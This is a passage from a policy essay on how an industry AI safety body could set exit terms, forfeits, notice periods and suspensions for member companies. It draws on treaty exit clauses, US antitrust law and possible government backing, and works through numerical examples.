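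Some penalties don't need a court order. An independent trustee could hold the deposit and pay it out when the auditor certifies that a company has left or broken its duties. The body could also cut off access to its own systems. In either case, the company would have to sue to recover what it had lost. If the body had to sue for the 35 instead, a company that saw only an even chance of a court awarding it would expect to lose 17.5, and leaving at once would be worth 42.5 to it.

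Duties such as admitting testers are harder to enforce, since the company has to act. The partners could name an arbitrator when they sign, give that person two weeks to decide, and require the company to keep admitting testers in the meantime. If the company defied the ruling, the other partners would still need a court, but they could ask it to enforce the ruling rather than try the whole dispute. A fast procedure makes mistakes more likely, so its orders should be temporary and easy to reverse.

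### Whether companies would still join

Strict terms may keep a company from signing at all. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of one day having a lead worth 200, and otherwise expects no useful lead. Its expected gain outside the body is 20. If it joins on terms of six months' notice and forfeits of 35, it gets 10 if no lead appears and 17.4 if one does, or 10.7 on average. It will stay out unless having its rivals bound by the same rules is worth at least another 9.3. With free exit it would join, since it would average 29, but it would leave as soon as the lead appeared.

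Governments make a similar choice when they negotiate treaties. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded the exit clauses of 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investors. Some treaties allow a country to leave at any time. Others allow it only after five years or several decades, and the strictest allow it only during a fixed window and renew automatically if the country misses it. Because the terms bind both sides, a country whose firms invest abroad can bind its partner only by giving up some of its own freedom to leave. Democracies in that position accepted longer commitments when the partner was less democratic and its promises therefore seemed less reliable. By the same reasoning, AI companies that distrust each other might accept strict terms.

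In data on 619 environmental agreements, Peacock and colleagues found that countries were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. They also cite Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), a study of 86 international agreements, which found that notice periods tended to be longer where the temptation to break the rules was stronger. A long notice period protects each member from another's sudden departure, so it can make joining safer.

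The comparison with AI companies is weak in one important respect. Peacock and colleagues note that signing a treaty with 24 months' notice is little more of a burden for a country than signing one with 12, but for an AI company, an extra year could be longer than its entire lead. Countries that plan to stay may also be the most willing to accept long notice, in which case the clause would not be what attracted them.

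The Paris climate agreement shows how an exit delay can last longer than a government's wish to leave. No country could withdraw in its first three years as a party, and withdrawal then took another twelve months. The United States announced its departure in June 2017 but could not leave until November 2020, and a new president brought it back after 107 days. A notice period might similarly last longer than the excitement around one model, if the company's leaders or their priorities changed before the period ended.

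Some treaties keep duties in force long after a country has left. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, warns that a long survival period can benefit a host country whose reputation has improved, contrary to the clause's purpose. Presumably, such a country can leave without immediately alarming its existing investors. A safety body's exit terms should therefore extend duties without extending benefits. A former member should keep protecting rivals' secrets and reporting incidents for some years, but should not be able to advertise its past certification.

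Founders could make strict exit terms easier to accept by having them take effect only once every leading company has signed. Each company would then know that it would be bound only if its main rivals were bound too.

### Who gets the leaver's shares

If the body is an equity joint venture, the agreement should include a call option over a departing company's shares, so that the company cannot use them to block decisions from outside. The remaining members should exercise the option together, in proportion to their holdings, or let the body cancel the shares. If one member could exercise it alone, a few departures might give that member control.

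The price paid for a departing company's shares could be nominal, because a body that charges only enough to cover its costs has no profits for a shareholder to claim. A higher price would reward the company for leaving and take money from the members that stayed.

For the same reason, a company that leaves voluntarily should have no put option. In the base example, a right to sell its shares for 20 would raise the value of leaving from 60 to 80. But a company might deserve its money back if the others had changed the body's purpose without its consent, as LSI Logic might have argued at SEMATECH. The agreement could let an independent panel approve a refund in such cases. The panel would have to define a change of purpose narrowly, or a company with a large lead could leave and claim a refund over a routine update of the tests.

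The agreement should also exclude shotgun clauses, which could let the richest member take over the body. An independent chair could instead have the casting vote when members deadlock on technical matters, such as whether a new test is sound. A drag-along right is also risky, because a majority could use it to sell the body to a buyer that wants to close it.

### Carrying on without the leaver

Even with a continuation clause, the remaining members need a reason to carry on. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves. But the departure of a regionally dominant country is associated with survival, and many such countries later return, often after reforms. A safety body that lost its biggest member might therefore recover, especially if the agreement set clear conditions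 for rejoining.

AI companies would find it harder than governments to carry on after a member left in one respect, because the former member would still be racing against them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much partial restraint achieves, using a model in which three companies race for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an outside scenario. A rule that held all three companies to a slow pace would cut the risk to 6%. If only one company slowed to that pace, the risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the full reduction and slightly less than a proportional one-third share. Partial restraint therefore achieves a fair amount in this model, but the company that slows gives up much of its chance of winning.

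The founders could divide members' duties into two groups. If a leading company left, limits on the speed of development would loosen automatically for the remaining members, but testing and incident reporting would continue. The company would then gain less by leaving, because its rivals could speed up at once. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that the threat of a future race can support restraint today. But carrying out the threat could start the race that the body exists to prevent. A temporary loosening that ended if the company returned would therefore be better.

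A departing company should also have to publish its reasons, and the body should publish a reply listing any concerns its testers had raised about the company's models. This would warn customers and regulators at little expense. It would probably deter a company less than losing a deposit would, since a company can always cite legal risk or a disagreement over methods. But a bland explanation is harder to defend if the body's reply describes a test that the company's model failed the previous month.

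### A temporary suspension instead of exit

Treaties often include escape clauses, which let a member temporarily set aside specific duties without leaving. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* describes suspensions, which differ because other members impose them on a country. A safety body could let a company stop delaying its releases for three months while still requiring it to admit testers, report incidents and keep its deposit at risk.

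Suppose the suspension lets a company keep a tenth of the value of its lead, along with 8 of the 10 that membership is worth. A company whose lead is worth 200 then gets 28 by suspending and 17.4 by leaving, so the body keeps a member it would have lost. But a company whose lead is worth 60 gets 14 by suspending and only 10 by staying fully bound, so the clause would also tempt companies that would otherwise have followed every rule.

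A suspension fee can lead the two companies to choose differently. If the fee is 5, the company with the larger lead gets 23 from suspending and still prefers that to leaving. The company with the smaller lead gets 9 and stays fully bound. With these numbers, any fee between about 4 and 10.6 would work, but the founders would have to guess the range in advance.

The agreement would also need to stop a company from suspending the rules for a model that has just failed a test for dangerous abilities, or from using repeated suspensions as a permanent exemption. Suspension is most useful for rules whose main drawback is delay, and it would be a poor way to relax a rule that prevents an immediate danger.

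### What competition law allows rivals to do

American competition law treats some agreements between rivals as illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) requires courts to apply this rule to contracts to carry out a research joint venture and to the standards work of standards bodies, judging conduct "on the basis of its reasonableness" (United States Code, *Rule of reason standard*, 2024). Companies that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount.

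The Act covers testing and exchanges of research information, so Felstead thinks joint work on safety tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how a member markets or supplies its own products, so it may not cover an agreement to pause development. Felstead proposes a narrow amendment to cover temporary pauses that respond to specific dangers and are open to review.

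He also compares the legal risks of different kinds of pause. A company that pauses on its own runs little risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. A contract among rivals to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor might get more lenient treatment if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. A pause required by law doesn't violate competition law.

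A moderate deposit should be fairly easy to defend as an exit term, since many ordinary ventures penalise a partner that breaks its commitments. A notice period that requires continued testing also seems defensible. A rule that stops a departing company from selling a new model for six months is much riskier, because the company's rivals would be restricting its output.

Denying a former member access to shared tools could look like a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. The result could differ if the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. A body owned by the leading AI companies might well meet that description, particularly if customers began to demand its certificate.

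The companies have little official guidance on any of this. Guidelines from 2000 protected some collaborations that had small market shares or faced at least three independent rivals in research, but Felstead doubts that they would have helped the leading AI companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the FTC acknowledged that this had left industry "without guidance", and the two agencies asked for comments on topics including "conditional dealing with competitors". They were still working on a replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

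AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's hostile response. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert doubted that safety could legally justify a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would make buildings unsafe.

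The lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it is likely to respond to a plan. The founders of a safety body could submit their exit terms with the rest of the agreement. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits. In September 2026 a suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

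The legally safest exit terms may therefore be too weak. Suppose the body keeps the deposit of 20, lets former members keep most of their licences, and requires testing during the notice period without delaying any product. The company can then take its full lead of 60 at once and lose only 25, so it leaves with a net gain of 35.

### What law or government backing could add

A law could directly reduce the gain from leaving. If every developer of highly capable models had to pass the same tests and observe the same release delays, a company that left the body would still have to follow those rules. The value of leaving might fall from 60 to 5, and the company would stay even without forfeits. Such a law would also remove the competition problem for the duties it imposed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that companies can't credibly promise to maintain safety standards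 unless someone outside can enforce them.

The content of the law would matter as much as its force. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence requires internal controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Making it binding would leave each company as eager to move fast as before. In Gan's model, companies offset part of any safety improvement by racing harder. Raising the share of computing power that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk only from 75% to about 54%. The same increase under a common limit on speed would cut it to about 4%. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions, but it is plausible that companies would race harder, since safer development makes speed less dangerous to the company that chooses it.

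Governments could also make membership more valuable without compelling anyone to join. If public agencies bought AI services only from members, staying might be worth 30 instead of 10. A company with a lead of 60 would then stay even without a notice period, because leaving would be worth only 25 after forfeits of 35, but a company with a lead of 200 would still leave.

A government might instead hold a single special share in the body, with no claim on its money but a veto over closing it or selling control. This would give the public a say in those decisions. The veto couldn't make the companies send good researchers or pay their dues, and a later government could use its position to press for looser tests. The Trump administration moved from threats to an accord within a month, which suggests that government support might last no longer than the companies' own.
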